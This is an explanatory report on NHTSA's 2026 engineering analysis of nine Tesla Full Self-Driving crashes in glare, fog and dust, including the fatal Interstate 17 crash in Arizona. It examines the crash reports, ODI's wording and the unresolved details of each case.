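# Tesla FSD crashes in fog, glare and dust: the nine cases in NHTSA's 2026 engineering analysis

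## What FSD is and how NHTSA came to investigate it

On March 18, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software into a second, deeper stage. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates a Tesla while a human driver supervises it. The investigation is based on nine crashes in conditions that reduce visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to detect when its cameras no longer have a clear enough view of the road, or warns the driver too late.

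NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) runs the case. On that day it closed the first stage, a preliminary evaluation (PE24031), and opened an engineering analysis (EA26002). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the two-page document that opened the new stage, gives an estimated total of 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage. Both stages cover the same models (S, X, 3, Y and Cybertruck), but ODI moved the last model year covered from 2024 to 2026. The larger figure includes most Teslas on US roads, but it is a poor guide to how many people use FSD regularly. In July 2026 ODI was still asking Tesla which of the cars had an active subscription.

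ODI learned of seven of the nine crashes from reports that a federal order requires Tesla to file, and it lists the other two as coming from the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) shows that none came from an owner's complaint to the agency. ODI counts one person killed and one injured but also lists two "injury incidents", and it does not explain the difference. In KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, Reuters reported one fatal crash and two with injuries. ODI is also looking at six more recent incidents, not included in the nine, that may belong to the same group.

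### What FSD does and what it leaves to the driver

Tesla first sold the software as FSD "Beta" and later renamed it FSD "Supervised". InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* notes that the new label is less ambiguous about the driver's job. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter in Tesla's Model S owner's manual, FSD attempts to drive to the destination once the driver switches it on. It follows curves, handles intersections and roundabouts, makes turns, enters and leaves highways, and changes lanes without asking the driver to confirm. It also sets the car's speed and its distance from the lead vehicle, the vehicle ahead in the same path. FSD has to detect a lead vehicle to slow down for it.

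FSD is a Level 2 system on the scale of driving automation set by SAE, an engineering society. The scale runs from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives everywhere by itself). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) follows SAE's definitions. A Level 2 system, or "partial driving automation", can control steering and speed at the same time under some circumstances, and the human driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over when the car signals. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch the car's mistakes even if it gives no warning.

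Tesla's manual also requires drivers to keep watching the road and to be prepared to step in at any moment. A cabin camera checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps looking away gets escalating warnings, and one who ignores them loses FSD for the rest of the drive. After five such "strikeouts", Tesla suspends the feature for a week. The camera can establish that the driver is facing forward, but not that the driver knows when the car can no longer detect what lies ahead.

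Tesla warns in the manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that poor visibility conditions, including direct sun and fog, "can significantly degrade performance". Tesla and NHTSA therefore agree that the weakness exists. They still have to settle whether the car detects the problem as it happens and alerts the driver.

### Cameras alone, and the software that checks them

FSD relies only on cameras to detect its surroundings, an approach Tesla calls Tesla Vision. Cameras at the front, rear and sides send images to a computer in the car, which uses neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to model the surroundings and choose a path through them. Tesla's cars used to carry radar too, which detects objects by bouncing radio waves off them. TTNews' *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021) reported that Tesla announced on May 25,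 2021 that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar. Elon Musk, the chief executive, had called radar one of the last "crutches" on the way to full autonomy. Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, according to Motor Authority.

The investigation covers cars from the 2016 model year onward, many of which were built with radar. ODI describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras and makes no exception for these cars.

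A camera pointed into a low sun still returns a picture, though a worse one, and the programs that interpret it still produce some answer about what is on the road. A separate piece of FSD's software, the degradation detection system, has to judge whether that answer is reliable. It is meant to notice when camera performance has fallen too far, which ODI calls a "degraded state", and warn the driver. On the day of the upgrade, ODI also issued a document closing the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which has the same title as the document opening the second. In it, ODI says that Tesla developed the detection system when it began moving to Tesla Vision in mid-2021, and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update.

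In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, ODI defines "reduced visibility conditions" as circumstances, such as airborne matter or light sources, that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because a car has wipers for rain and headlights for darkness. Glare is harder to place. ODI names it as one of the conditions it is investigating, but also notes that a camera may cope with light shining into its sensor by adjusting the exposure.

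During the first stage of the investigation, ODI narrowed its description of the possible defect. When ODI opened the case in October 2024, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as a failure of FSD's "engineering controls to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could cover almost any mistake the car made in fog. By March 2026 the alleged defect was a failure of the degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". This is probably easier to test. ODI needs to show that the system either failed to detect that the cameras could not see well or detected it and did not warn the driver in time, without having to show that a camera-only car should be able to see through dust.

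### Preliminary evaluation and engineering analysis

A defect investigation at NHTSA normally has two stages, which the agency describes in *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). In a preliminary evaluation, investigators formally ask the manufacturer for technical information and records of similar incidents, then assess whether the material supports a finding of unreasonable risk. If they need more information, testing or analysis, the agency escalates the case to an engineering analysis. Investigators can then send further requests, question other carmakers for comparison, and call on NHTSA's vehicle test centre or its special crash investigators. They may use those resources in the first stage too, but mostly use them in the second.

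An upgrade is therefore not a finding that a defect exists. ODI closes an engineering analysis if the evidence is insufficient. More often, when there is a defect, the manufacturer files a recall before the agency reaches a formal finding. If the evidence is sufficient and the manufacturer has not acted, ODI may put the case before a panel of NHTSA experts and then send a letter requesting a recall. Beyond that, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, and the Department of Justice can go to court to compel one. A recall obliges the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge, which it can do through an over-the-air software update.

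NHTSA says it can request a recall after either stage of an investigation, so Reuters slightly overstated the engineering analysis's role by describing it as a required step before the agency can seek one. The upgrade suggests that ODI found enough in the first stage to continue investigating, but not enough to reach a conclusion.

Before opening an investigation, ODI ranks suspected defects by how often they occur and how much harm they can do. Its generic ranking table bases severity on the likely injury and on whether a typical driver would notice the fault through warning lights, messages or sounds. A fault that can kill and gives the driver little or no warning gets the highest severity level, which puts it above the lowest risk category even at the lowest frequency. ODI has more specific tables for particular hazards, so the generic table does not give a score for FSD. It still helps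 explain why an agency would pursue nine crashes among millions of cars when the complaint is that the system did not warn drivers.

NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. The preliminary evaluation in this case took 17 months. If ODI met its target for the engineering analysis, it would finish by mid-September 2027.

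### The crash reports behind the case

The case began with SGO reports. The initials stand for Standing General Order, an order NHTSA first issued in 2021 that requires named manufacturers to report certain crashes of vehicles with driving automation. For a Level 2 system, the manufacturer must report a crash on a public road if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it and if the crash had one of these results:

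- a death;
- a person taken to hospital for treatment;
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car;
- an air bag going off.

The manufacturer must file the report within five days of learning of the crash. These rules date from June 2025. Tesla filed the four reports that started this case under an earlier version of the order, which set a one-day deadline for some crashes.

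An SGO report gives the car's model, the month and place of the crash, the type of road, the surface conditions, what the car hit, whether the police investigated, and a narrative of the events before, during and after the crash. ODI sees more of the report than the public does, because a manufacturer can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three items an outsider would most want to read about a crash in fog: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative.

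NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes other limits of the reports. Manufacturers file before they have verified the facts, and a first report may be incomplete. A company whose cars send back a lot of data will hear about more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, so a high count may partly reflect good data collection. The reports also contain no mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says the agency did not design the programme to compare technologies. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year from all manufacturers. ODI can use an SGO report to decide where to look, but it has to ask the manufacturer for any further information.

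The public record of the case so far has three main dates:

- **October 17, 2024:** ODI opens the preliminary evaluation after finding four SGO reports of crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD on.
- **March 18, 2026:** ODI upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, now with nine crashes. The news became public the next day.
- **July 2, 2026:** ODI sends Tesla the information request for the second stage, with 24 numbered questions.

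In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into alleged traffic violations by FSD, rather than its performance in poor visibility. That investigation covers 2.88 million Teslas and followed more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes.

### From the camera to the driver

A crash of the kind ODI describes begins when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera picture so badly that FSD misses a vehicle, a person or the path ahead. For a warning to prevent the crash, the degradation detection system must recognise that the picture has gone bad, and the car must alert the driver with a message or sound that a person will notice and understand. The driver must then look up, work out what is wrong, and brake or steer. All of this has to happen in the seconds between the loss of sight and the impact, so the longer the software takes, the less time the driver has to react.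 In its July letter, ODI asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, to alert the driver after first detecting it, and to switch FSD off after the alert.

A driver who sees fog ahead can brake without waiting for an alert, and Level 2 supervision requires this. But ODI writes in the same letter that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

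## The fatal crash on Interstate 17 in Arizona

The only death among the nine crashes happened in November 2023 on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. A 2021 Model Y hit a stopped Toyota 4Runner and killed 71-year-old Johna Story, who had got out to help direct traffic around an earlier collision. NHTSA lists the crash as SGO report 13781-8004. *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, calls Story's death the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation technology.

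The public knows more about this crash than about the other eight, largely because Bloomberg obtained videos and photographs of it through public-records requests. But the evidence shows much more about the road and the people on it than about the software.

### The scene, according to police

The Arizona Department of Public Safety described the crash to reporters in October 2024, after NHTSA had opened its investigation. CBS News' *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death* gives the fullest account. Just after 5 p.m. on November 27, two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane. The 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help with traffic control. A red Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two people. Story, who was from Mesa, died at the scene.

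Raul Garcia, the department's spokesman, said that the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes and that glare had also contributed to the first collision. The sun's position fits this. Near Rimrock it sets at about 5:17 p.m. at that time of year, so just after 5 it is only about two degrees above a level horizon in the west-southwest, almost straight ahead of anyone driving in that direction.

Police did not say how much time passed between the two collisions. Transport Topics reports that Story died "moments" after she stepped out, so the road may have been obstructed for only minutes. The police account mentions people on foot trying to slow the traffic, but no flares or emergency vehicles.

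### The car's own video

Bloomberg had published footage from the Model Y by June 4, 2025, when Axios (2025) recommended it. According to Carscoops, the video shows direct sunlight on the horizon hiding the road ahead. A car in the right lane slows, other vehicles are stopped on the right shoulder, and a bystander waves at the traffic. The Model Y veers left, then back toward the road, and hits the 4Runner and Story head-on.

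The video confirms that the camera had lost much of its view of the road, which is the condition ODI is investigating. It also shows that the picture still contained signs of trouble, at least for a viewer who knows a crash is coming. This does not prove that FSD could have detected those signs, because the published clip may differ from the image the software processed, and a viewer has more time to study it than the car had. The clip also does not show what the driver saw, since human eyes and cameras handle glare differently.

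In a written statement to police, quoted by Carscoops, the driver apologised and said that everything had happened very fast and that cars were stopped in front of him. By the time he saw them, he wrote, "I had no place to go to avoid them." If that is accurate, he saw the cars before the impact, but too late to do much about it. He did not say in the statement where he was looking in the seconds before, or whether the glare had already made him think about slowing down.

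### Speed, steering and any alert

Transport Topics reports that the Model Y was travelling "at high speed" but gives no figure. NHTSA should have one, because the agency requires it in crash reports. NHTSA's *Incident Report Form*, which contains the instructions for an earlier version of the report, includes boxes for the car's speed before the crash and the posted limit. At 70 mph, a typical freeway speed, a car covers about 100 feet every second, so a difference of two or three seconds in when the stopped vehicles became visible could determine whether braking would have helped. Neither Carscoops' description of the video nor the police account gives the number of seconds they were visible before the crash.

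The swerve is the most informative thing the car is known to have done, but also the hardest to interpret. If the driver turned the wheel, he had reacted and was overriding FSD, which may have been off by the time of the impact. If FSD turned it, the software had either detected an obstacle very late or lost track of where the lane went. These would be quite different failures, and the video alone probably cannot show which one occurred, though Tesla's data from the car might. Carscoops does not mention any braking, but its short written summary of the video could easily have left it out.

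It is also unknown whether the driver received an alert. In the document that closed the first stage of the investigation, NHTSA said of the crashes as a group, including the Arizona crash, that FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its view "and/or" did not provide alerts until immediately before the crash. That wording covers both a car that gave no warning and one that gave a warning in the last second, and ODI does not say which happened on Interstate 17.

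ODI also writes that in "each of these crashes" FSD lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected one. That sentence directly follows one about additional crashes that ODI found in Tesla's responses, so it may refer only to those. It therefore doesn't establish that FSD never detected the 4Runner, though that may seem likely.

The sun was in the driver's eyes, so an earlier alert could not have given him a clear view of the road. It could have warned him that the glare was also impairing FSD's cameras, and he might then have braked. A driver who believed that the cameras could still detect the road had less reason to slow down. The missing record of alerts is therefore important to the case.

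### How the crash came to be linked to FSD

According to Carscoops, neither the officers nor the driver mentioned FSD, Autopilot (Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system) or even cruise control in the police report. Carscoops therefore concluded that the police report did not support Bloomberg's statement that FSD was on, and guessed that Bloomberg might have seen a confidential report to NHTSA.

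The evidence that FSD was on during the crash comes from Tesla itself, which had no obvious reason to invent it. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA, and in October 2024 the agency publicly counted it among the four FSD crashes that started the investigation. An Associated Press story carried by KQED gives both the agency's database entry (a 2021 Model Y, a pedestrian killed, Rimrock, November 2023) and the police account of the same event.

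Tesla's report leaves open whether FSD was still engaged at impact, however. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the public crash data, the 30-second window also applies to the field that records which system was engaged. The driver could therefore have switched FSD off up to 30 seconds before the crash, and a car at 70 mph travels more than half a mile in that time.

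The same field records only whether the system was driver assistance or fully automated, so it does not distinguish FSD from Autopilot. ODI must have used other information to describe this as an FSD crash, perhaps the written narrative or its later discussions with Tesla about individual incidents. On the reporting form, NHTSA instructs manufacturers to list in the narrative every feature that was on before the crash and to describe any that switched off before impact. If Tesla followed those instructions, ODI has known since 2024 whether FSD was still driving when the car reached the 4Runner.

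Tesla filed the report on June 27, 2024, seven months after the crash. According to ODI, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three crashes, but ODI does not say whether this was one of them.

A report filed seven months after the crash looks late, but the gap alone does not prove that Tesla broke the rule, because the deadline depends on when Tesla learned of the crash, a date that NHTSA records separately. The delay does fit a wider concern at NHTSA, which told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had opened an audit after identifying numerous Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla may not have heard of this death until June 2024, but that would be easier to assess if the company published the date it learned of the crash.

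### November 27 or November 28

Police date the crash to November 27, and NHTSA dates it to November 28. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* also gives November 28, but it relies heavily on NHTSA's findings, so it is probably not independent support for that date.

The discrepancy in dates is probably due to time zones. Computer logs often use universal time, which is seven hours ahead of Arizona, so a crash in Rimrock "just after 5 p.m." on November 27 would be logged just after midnight on November 28. The reported time supports this explanation, because a crash at 4:50 p.m. would have had the same date in both time zones.

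This explanation is still an inference that no source confirms. NHTSA's form requires the local time of the crash, so a company filling it in from a computer log should have converted the entry. But the form has separate boxes for the date and the time, and the instructions specify "local" only for the time, so someone could have converted the time and not the date. Outsiders cannot check which day Tesla entered, because NHTSA publishes only the month and year. A typing error by Tesla or ODI would produce the same result.

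The police date is the better one to use because it comes from the agency that handled the scene and is attached to a local time. The glare doesn't help in choosing between the dates, since the sun is in almost the same place at the same hour on consecutive evenings. The difference doesn't affect the defect investigation, but it could mislead anyone matching the police file to NHTSA's records.

### No charge, but a finding about speed

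Police did not charge the driver. Garcia's explanation was that the collision happened because the sun was in his eyes.

*NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*, a post on an Arizona cycling-law blog, reports that the state's record of the crash (Arizona Department of Transportation incident 4118066) lists the driver's "speed too fast for conditions" as a contributing factor. This finding is not a charge or a conviction. The post argues that glare does not excuse the driver, because a driver who cannot see has to slow down, and running into something ahead breaks Arizona's basic speed law. It is not known whether police issued the driver a traffic citation.

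Garcia's explanation and the crash record are easier to reconcile than the post suggests. Glare can explain why the driver did not see the stopped vehicles sooner, and the car's speed explains why he could not stop once he saw them. Neither account considers FSD. If FSD was on, it was controlling the car's speed, although the driver could still have braked. Police with no indication of FSD in their file would naturally attribute the speed to the driver alone.

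If FSD was still driving, it continued into the glare at a speed the state considered too high for the visibility. It may not have detected how poor its view had become, which is the defect ODI suspects, or it may have detected the problem but not been programmed to slow down. The crash record cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not show whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

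### The lawsuit and its settlement

Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. Bloomberg reported in late June 2026 that the case had settled. According to Transport Topics, the daughter's lawyer, Dustin Birch, told Bloomberg that "my client is happy to put this behind her". The terms are secret, and a lawyer for Tesla did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

Engadget's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* dates the suit to 2023. If that is right, the family sued within five weeks of the crash, and Tesla probably knew about the death well before reporting it to NHTSA. But the Transport Topics and Electrek accounts give no filing date, and Engadget may have confused the year of the suit with the year of the crash. Engadget's date alone is not enough evidence to conclude that Tesla reported late.

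The settlement ended the dispute without a court deciding whether FSD was defective, whether the driver was negligent, or how to divide the blame between them. The terms are secret, so it is unclear how much Tesla paid or whether the driver contributed. Electrek reads more into the settlement, pointing out that Elon Musk once promised that Tesla would never settle an unjust case against it. That is a fair criticism of Musk's promise, but the settlement is poor evidence about what happened on Interstate 17, because companies also settle cases they expect to win, if only to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

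The larger loss from the settlement is probably the evidence a trial might have brought out, including the car's speed, who or what turned the wheel, and whether an alert sounded. Electrek cites a Florida case over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, in which an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The jury found Tesla 33 percent liable, and the judgment against the company was $243 million. ODI can still demand the Arizona crash records from Tesla, but the public now depends on what the agency chooses to release.

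## The other eight crashes and the pattern NHTSA describes

ODI has published much less about the other eight crashes than police and reporters have about the one in Arizona. Press accounts give the month and place of three of them, in California, Virginia and Ohio. For another three, ODI has published a report number but no description, and for the last two it has published neither. ODI describes what went wrong in the crashes as a group, in a few sentences that are easy to misread.

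### How ODI arrived at nine

ODI opened the case in October 2024 with four SGO reports: 13781-8004, which is the Arizona crash, and 13781-7181, -7381 and -7767. All of Tesla's report numbers start with 13781. By March 2026 ODI had added -7964, -8977 and -9267, plus two crashes in the "Manufacturer" column of its table. NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla refers to "nine (9) countable crashes" and gives SGO numbers "when available". It lists the same seven numbers, so the two crashes in the "Manufacturer" column probably have no SGO report.

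That would not necessarily mean that Tesla broke the reporting order. A minor collision might not have qualified even under the earlier rules, which NHTSA summarised in 2022 and which also covered crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), its first formal letter to Tesla in the case, ODI asked for more than the order requires. It requested details of every FSD crash in reduced visibility that Tesla knew of, including those with only property damage and those without an SGO report. Tesla may have disclosed the two extra crashes in its answer. ODI's table is consistent with this, as its manufacturer column shows no injuries or deaths.

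Tesla's answer is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its response secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. A later response has no public version because Tesla requested secrecy for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

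ODI also seems to have looked at more crashes than it counted. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a December letter in the same case file, accompanied Tesla's answer to a request for data on 22 SGO incidents. Three months later, ODI's count included only seven crashes with SGO reports. The letter does not identify the 22 incidents or what they had in common, and the seven may not all have been among them. Some of the others may have happened in clear air or with FSD off. The nine are the crashes ODI judged to fit the case, and outsiders can't check how it made that judgment.

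In 2024, ODI counted a crash if FSD was on at any point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. In the July 2026 letter, ODI cut the limit to 15 seconds but still referred to nine crashes. If all nine meet the shorter limit, no driver had switched FSD off more than 15 seconds before impact. ODI does not say whether it rechecked them.

### The nine crashes in a table

In the table, "not found" means that neither ODI's documents nor the press accounts include the detail, although NHTSA's crash database may. "Not public" marks the two crashes for which ODI has released no report number or description. The report numbers for the California, Virginia and Ohio crashes are inferences, explained below the table.

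| Report | Date | Place | Model | Condition | Object struck | Speed | People hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13781-8004 | November 2023 | Rimrock, Arizona | 2021 Model Y | Sun glare | Stopped Toyota 4Runner and a pedestrian | Not found | One killed |
| 13781-7181 (probable match) | January 2024 | Nipton, California | Model 3 | Dust storm | Another car | Not found | None reported |
| 13781-7381 (probable match) | March 2024 | Red Mills, Virginia | Model 3 | Cloudy | Another car | Not found | None reported |
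| 13781-7767 (probable match) | May 2024 | Collinsville, Ohio | Model 3 | Fog | Stationary object | Not found | One minor injury |
| 13781-7964 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | No death; injury unclear |
| 13781-8977 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | No death; injury unclear |
| 13781-9267 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | No death; injury unclear |
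| No public number | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | None listed |
| No public number | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | None listed |

The months, towns and car models of the California, Virginia and Ohio crashes come from Notebookcheck's *Tesla Model Y pedestrian fatality crash probed for FSD performance*. Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* gives the same months and adds the dust storm, the cloud and the fog. But Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes* places all three crashes between March and May 2024, which would rule out January for California. The first two articles may share a source, so their agreement is weak evidence for the January date.

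The report numbers seem to follow the order of filing. In a table from NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot, the numbers for fatal Tesla crashes rise with the date, from about -3300 in July 2022 to -5996 in July 2023. Numbering by filing order would explain why the Arizona crash has the highest number of the original four even though it happened first. Tesla did not report it until June 27, 2024.

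Between -5996 and -8004, the report numbers rose by an average of about 175 a month. If the rate was steady, Tesla would have filed -7181 in early February 2024, -7381 in mid-March and -7767 in mid-May. Since a company can't report a crash before it happens, -7181 would have to be the January crash in California and -7381 the March crash in Virginia, which leaves -7767 for Ohio. This suggests that Engadget got the date of the California crash wrong. But the numbers don't always rise steadily (they jumped by more than 1,200 between reports on two Tesla crashes in October and November 2025), so these matches are likely but not certain.

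The Virginia crash is the least obvious fit. A cloudy sky does not hide a car, so it would not by itself meet ODI's definition of reduced visibility. The sun may have broken through, or there may have been mist that the weather entry did not capture. ODI can read the narrative in Tesla's report, so it probably had a better reason to include the crash than the one-word weather entry reported in the press.

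Report -7964 has a lower number than the Arizona report, so Tesla probably filed it by late June 2024. If so, ODI had the report for almost four months before opening the case but did not include it in the original four. Perhaps the report did not indicate poor visibility, and ODI learned of it only when Tesla supplied more data. In that case, searching SGO reports for words like "fog" and "glare" would miss some relevant crashes.

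NHTSA's public crash data probably contains many of the missing details. Electrek matched a heavily redacted Tesla report to a fatal crash near Pattonsburg, Missouri, because the report still showed the place, month, model and type of object struck. (Tesla had entered the time in universal time, which makes a time-zone error a more likely explanation for the two dates given for the Arizona crash.) Speeds are often public too. But according to Electrek, Tesla has blacked out three items in its reports on fatal crashes, including the account of what the car did. These are the three items that a manufacturer can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. If Tesla did the same here, the public data could fill in much of the table but would not show whether FSD warned the driver.

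ODI should be able to find that out. In its 2024 letter, it asked Tesla for the speed at impact in each crash, the number of visibility alerts during the drive, and the time between the last alert and the crash. It also asked for available video, police reports and data logs. In July 2026 it asked for nearly all of this again, along with a reconstruction of what the car's screen would have shown the driver just before the crash. ODI may have repeated the request because Tesla's first answers were incomplete, or just because it wanted the same data for crashes found since.

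### One injury or two

News outlets report different numbers of injuries because they used different rows of ODI's March 2026 table, which lists two "injury incidents" but only one injury. Reuters used the incident count. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* and *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (July 2026) both report one death and one injury.

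Two injury crashes should mean at least two injured people. The table makes sense if ODI counts the Arizona crash as an injury incident but counts Johna Story only as a death. The other injury incident would then be the Ohio crash, which caused one minor injury.

But ODI did not count this way in October 2024. The Arizona and Ohio crashes were both in the original four, and NHTSA listed one injury incident, one injury and one death, and wrote that "one additional crash" besides the fatal one involved an injury. Either ODI changed its method between the two tables, or one of the three SGO crashes it added later also injured someone and ODI failed to update the number of people hurt. The second injury incident can't be one of the two crashes in the manufacturer column, because ODI lists no injuries there.

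"One death and one injury" is the better summary because it matches ODI's count of people. Reuters' version is correct only if there was a second injured survivor, who may exist but is not in ODI's total.

### What ODI says went wrong

ODI's main finding about the crashes is a single sentence. NHTSA writes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD's degradation detection system failed to notice ordinary road conditions that were impairing the cameras' view "and/or" gave no alert about worsening camera performance "until immediately before the crash occurred". The "and/or" allows for three kinds of failure:

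- The system did not detect the glare, fog or dust.
- The system detected the condition, but the driver got no alert until immediately before the crash.
- The system did not detect the condition, and the driver also got an alert only at the last moment.

ODI distinguishes between the condition on the road and its effect on the cameras, so the last of these is not a contradiction. Software could fail to recognise fog and still raise an alert once the camera image had become useless.

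A car can also detect a problem without warning the driver. When ODI asked Tesla in 2024 to count the visibility alerts before each crash, it divided them into visual alerts, visual alerts with a sound, and "non-driver facing" alerts. The last kind would show that the software had detected something, but would not warn the driver.

ODI has not published how many of the nine crashes involved each kind of failure. If the software mostly failed to detect the conditions, Tesla would need a better detector. If it mostly detected them but warned late, Tesla might only need to make the existing detector trigger an alert sooner, though this would cause more false alarms.

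ODI counts a crash only if something impaired the car's view of the road, so all nine necessarily involved impaired vision. The missing or late warnings are more informative, because the definition doesn't require them. ODI could have found crashes in which FSD warned the driver in time and the driver ignored the warning, but it reports none among the crashes it reviewed.

ODI is more cautious in its conclusions about the system as a whole. It writes that the data "raise concerns" that the detection system fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers appropriately. The document that opened the engineering analysis extends those concerns to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". But ODI says earlier in that document that it doesn't know when Tesla deployed the update or which cars have it, so its concern about the updated version probably doesn't come from crashes it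 knew had happened with the update installed. The concern may come from Tesla's analysis, which found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. By that estimate, the other six would probably have happened anyway. The document closing the first stage includes the same estimate but doesn't extend the concern to the updated system.

### Whether FSD missed a lead vehicle in all nine crashes

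ODI also writes that "in each of these crashes" FSD lost track of a lead vehicle in its path or never detected one. Electrek's March 2026 article applies this to the crashes in general, but ODI's text supports a narrower reading.

The sentence comes right after one about missing or late warnings in the "additional crashes" that ODI found in Tesla's responses, and it says that FSD "also" lost or missed a lead vehicle, so "these" most naturally refers to the additional crashes.

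Comparing the two documents from March 18, 2026 strengthens this reading. In the document opening the engineering analysis, ODI describes the reviewed crashes first, then the additional ones, then the lead vehicles, so a reader could take "these crashes" to mean both groups. In the document closing the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA puts the general description of the reviewed crashes two paragraphs after the lead-vehicle sentence, so "these crashes" can hardly refer to that description. This is still not conclusive, because ODI mentions "the 9 incidents" earlier in the same paragraph as the lead-vehicle sentence and may have meant all of them.

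The additional crashes are probably the five that ODI added to the original four during its preliminary evaluation, which aimed in part to find similar crashes. On the narrow reading, then, ODI has said that FSD lost or missed a lead vehicle in those five crashes, which are among the ones the public knows least about.

The little that is known about the original four crashes fits the narrow reading slightly better. The cars in California and Virginia hit other cars, which may or may not have been ahead of them in the same lane, and the Model Y in Arizona hit a stopped 4Runner. But the Model 3 in Ohio hit what Tom's Guide calls a "stationary object", which is an unusual way to describe a vehicle. If it was a pole or a barrier, there may have been no lead vehicle for FSD to lose track of. The phrase could also mean a parked car, so this case doesn't settle the question.

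The difference affects how strong ODI's case is. The software can still detect the car ahead when a camera's view of the road is poor, and a crash could then have some other cause, such as a bad decision about when to brake. If FSD lost or never detected the vehicle it hit, the impaired view is a much more convincing explanation. ODI may have evidence of this for all nine crashes, but in its published wording it clearly claims this only for the additional ones.

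ODI also does not say how often FSD lost a vehicle it had been tracking and how often it never detected one. When FSD loses a vehicle it was tracking, the software could in principle treat the disappearance as a reason to slow down, which it cannot do if it never detected the vehicle.

### Six more recent incidents

In March 2026 ODI said it would also analyse six recent incidents that are "potentially related". These are separate from the nine, and counting them together would be a mistake, because ODI has published only their report numbers and has not said that visibility played a role in any of them.

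The report numbers can be used to estimate roughly when Tesla filed the reports. In Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an independent copy of part of NHTSA's data, Tesla's reports and those of other companies seem to share one running count. Report -13543, from the robotaxi company Waymo, concerns a crash in January 2026. The six reports with higher numbers should therefore date from between that month and March 18, when ODI named them. The dated Tesla crashes nearest in number to the two earlier reports happened in September 2025 (another page of *SGO Crash Reports*), October (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11986*) and November (its *Report 13781-13237*).

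| Report | Probable time of filing | Place, model, condition, injury |
|---|---|---|
| 13781-11937 | Autumn 2025 | Not found |
| 13781-13211 | Late 2025 | Not found |
| 13781-13569 | January to mid-March 2026 | Not found |
| 13781-13633 | January to mid-March 2026 | Not found |
| 13781-13693 | January to mid-March 2026 | Not found |
| 13781-13788 | January to mid-March 2026 | Not found |

These are estimates of when Tesla filed the reports. The crashes themselves could be older, as the Arizona case shows.

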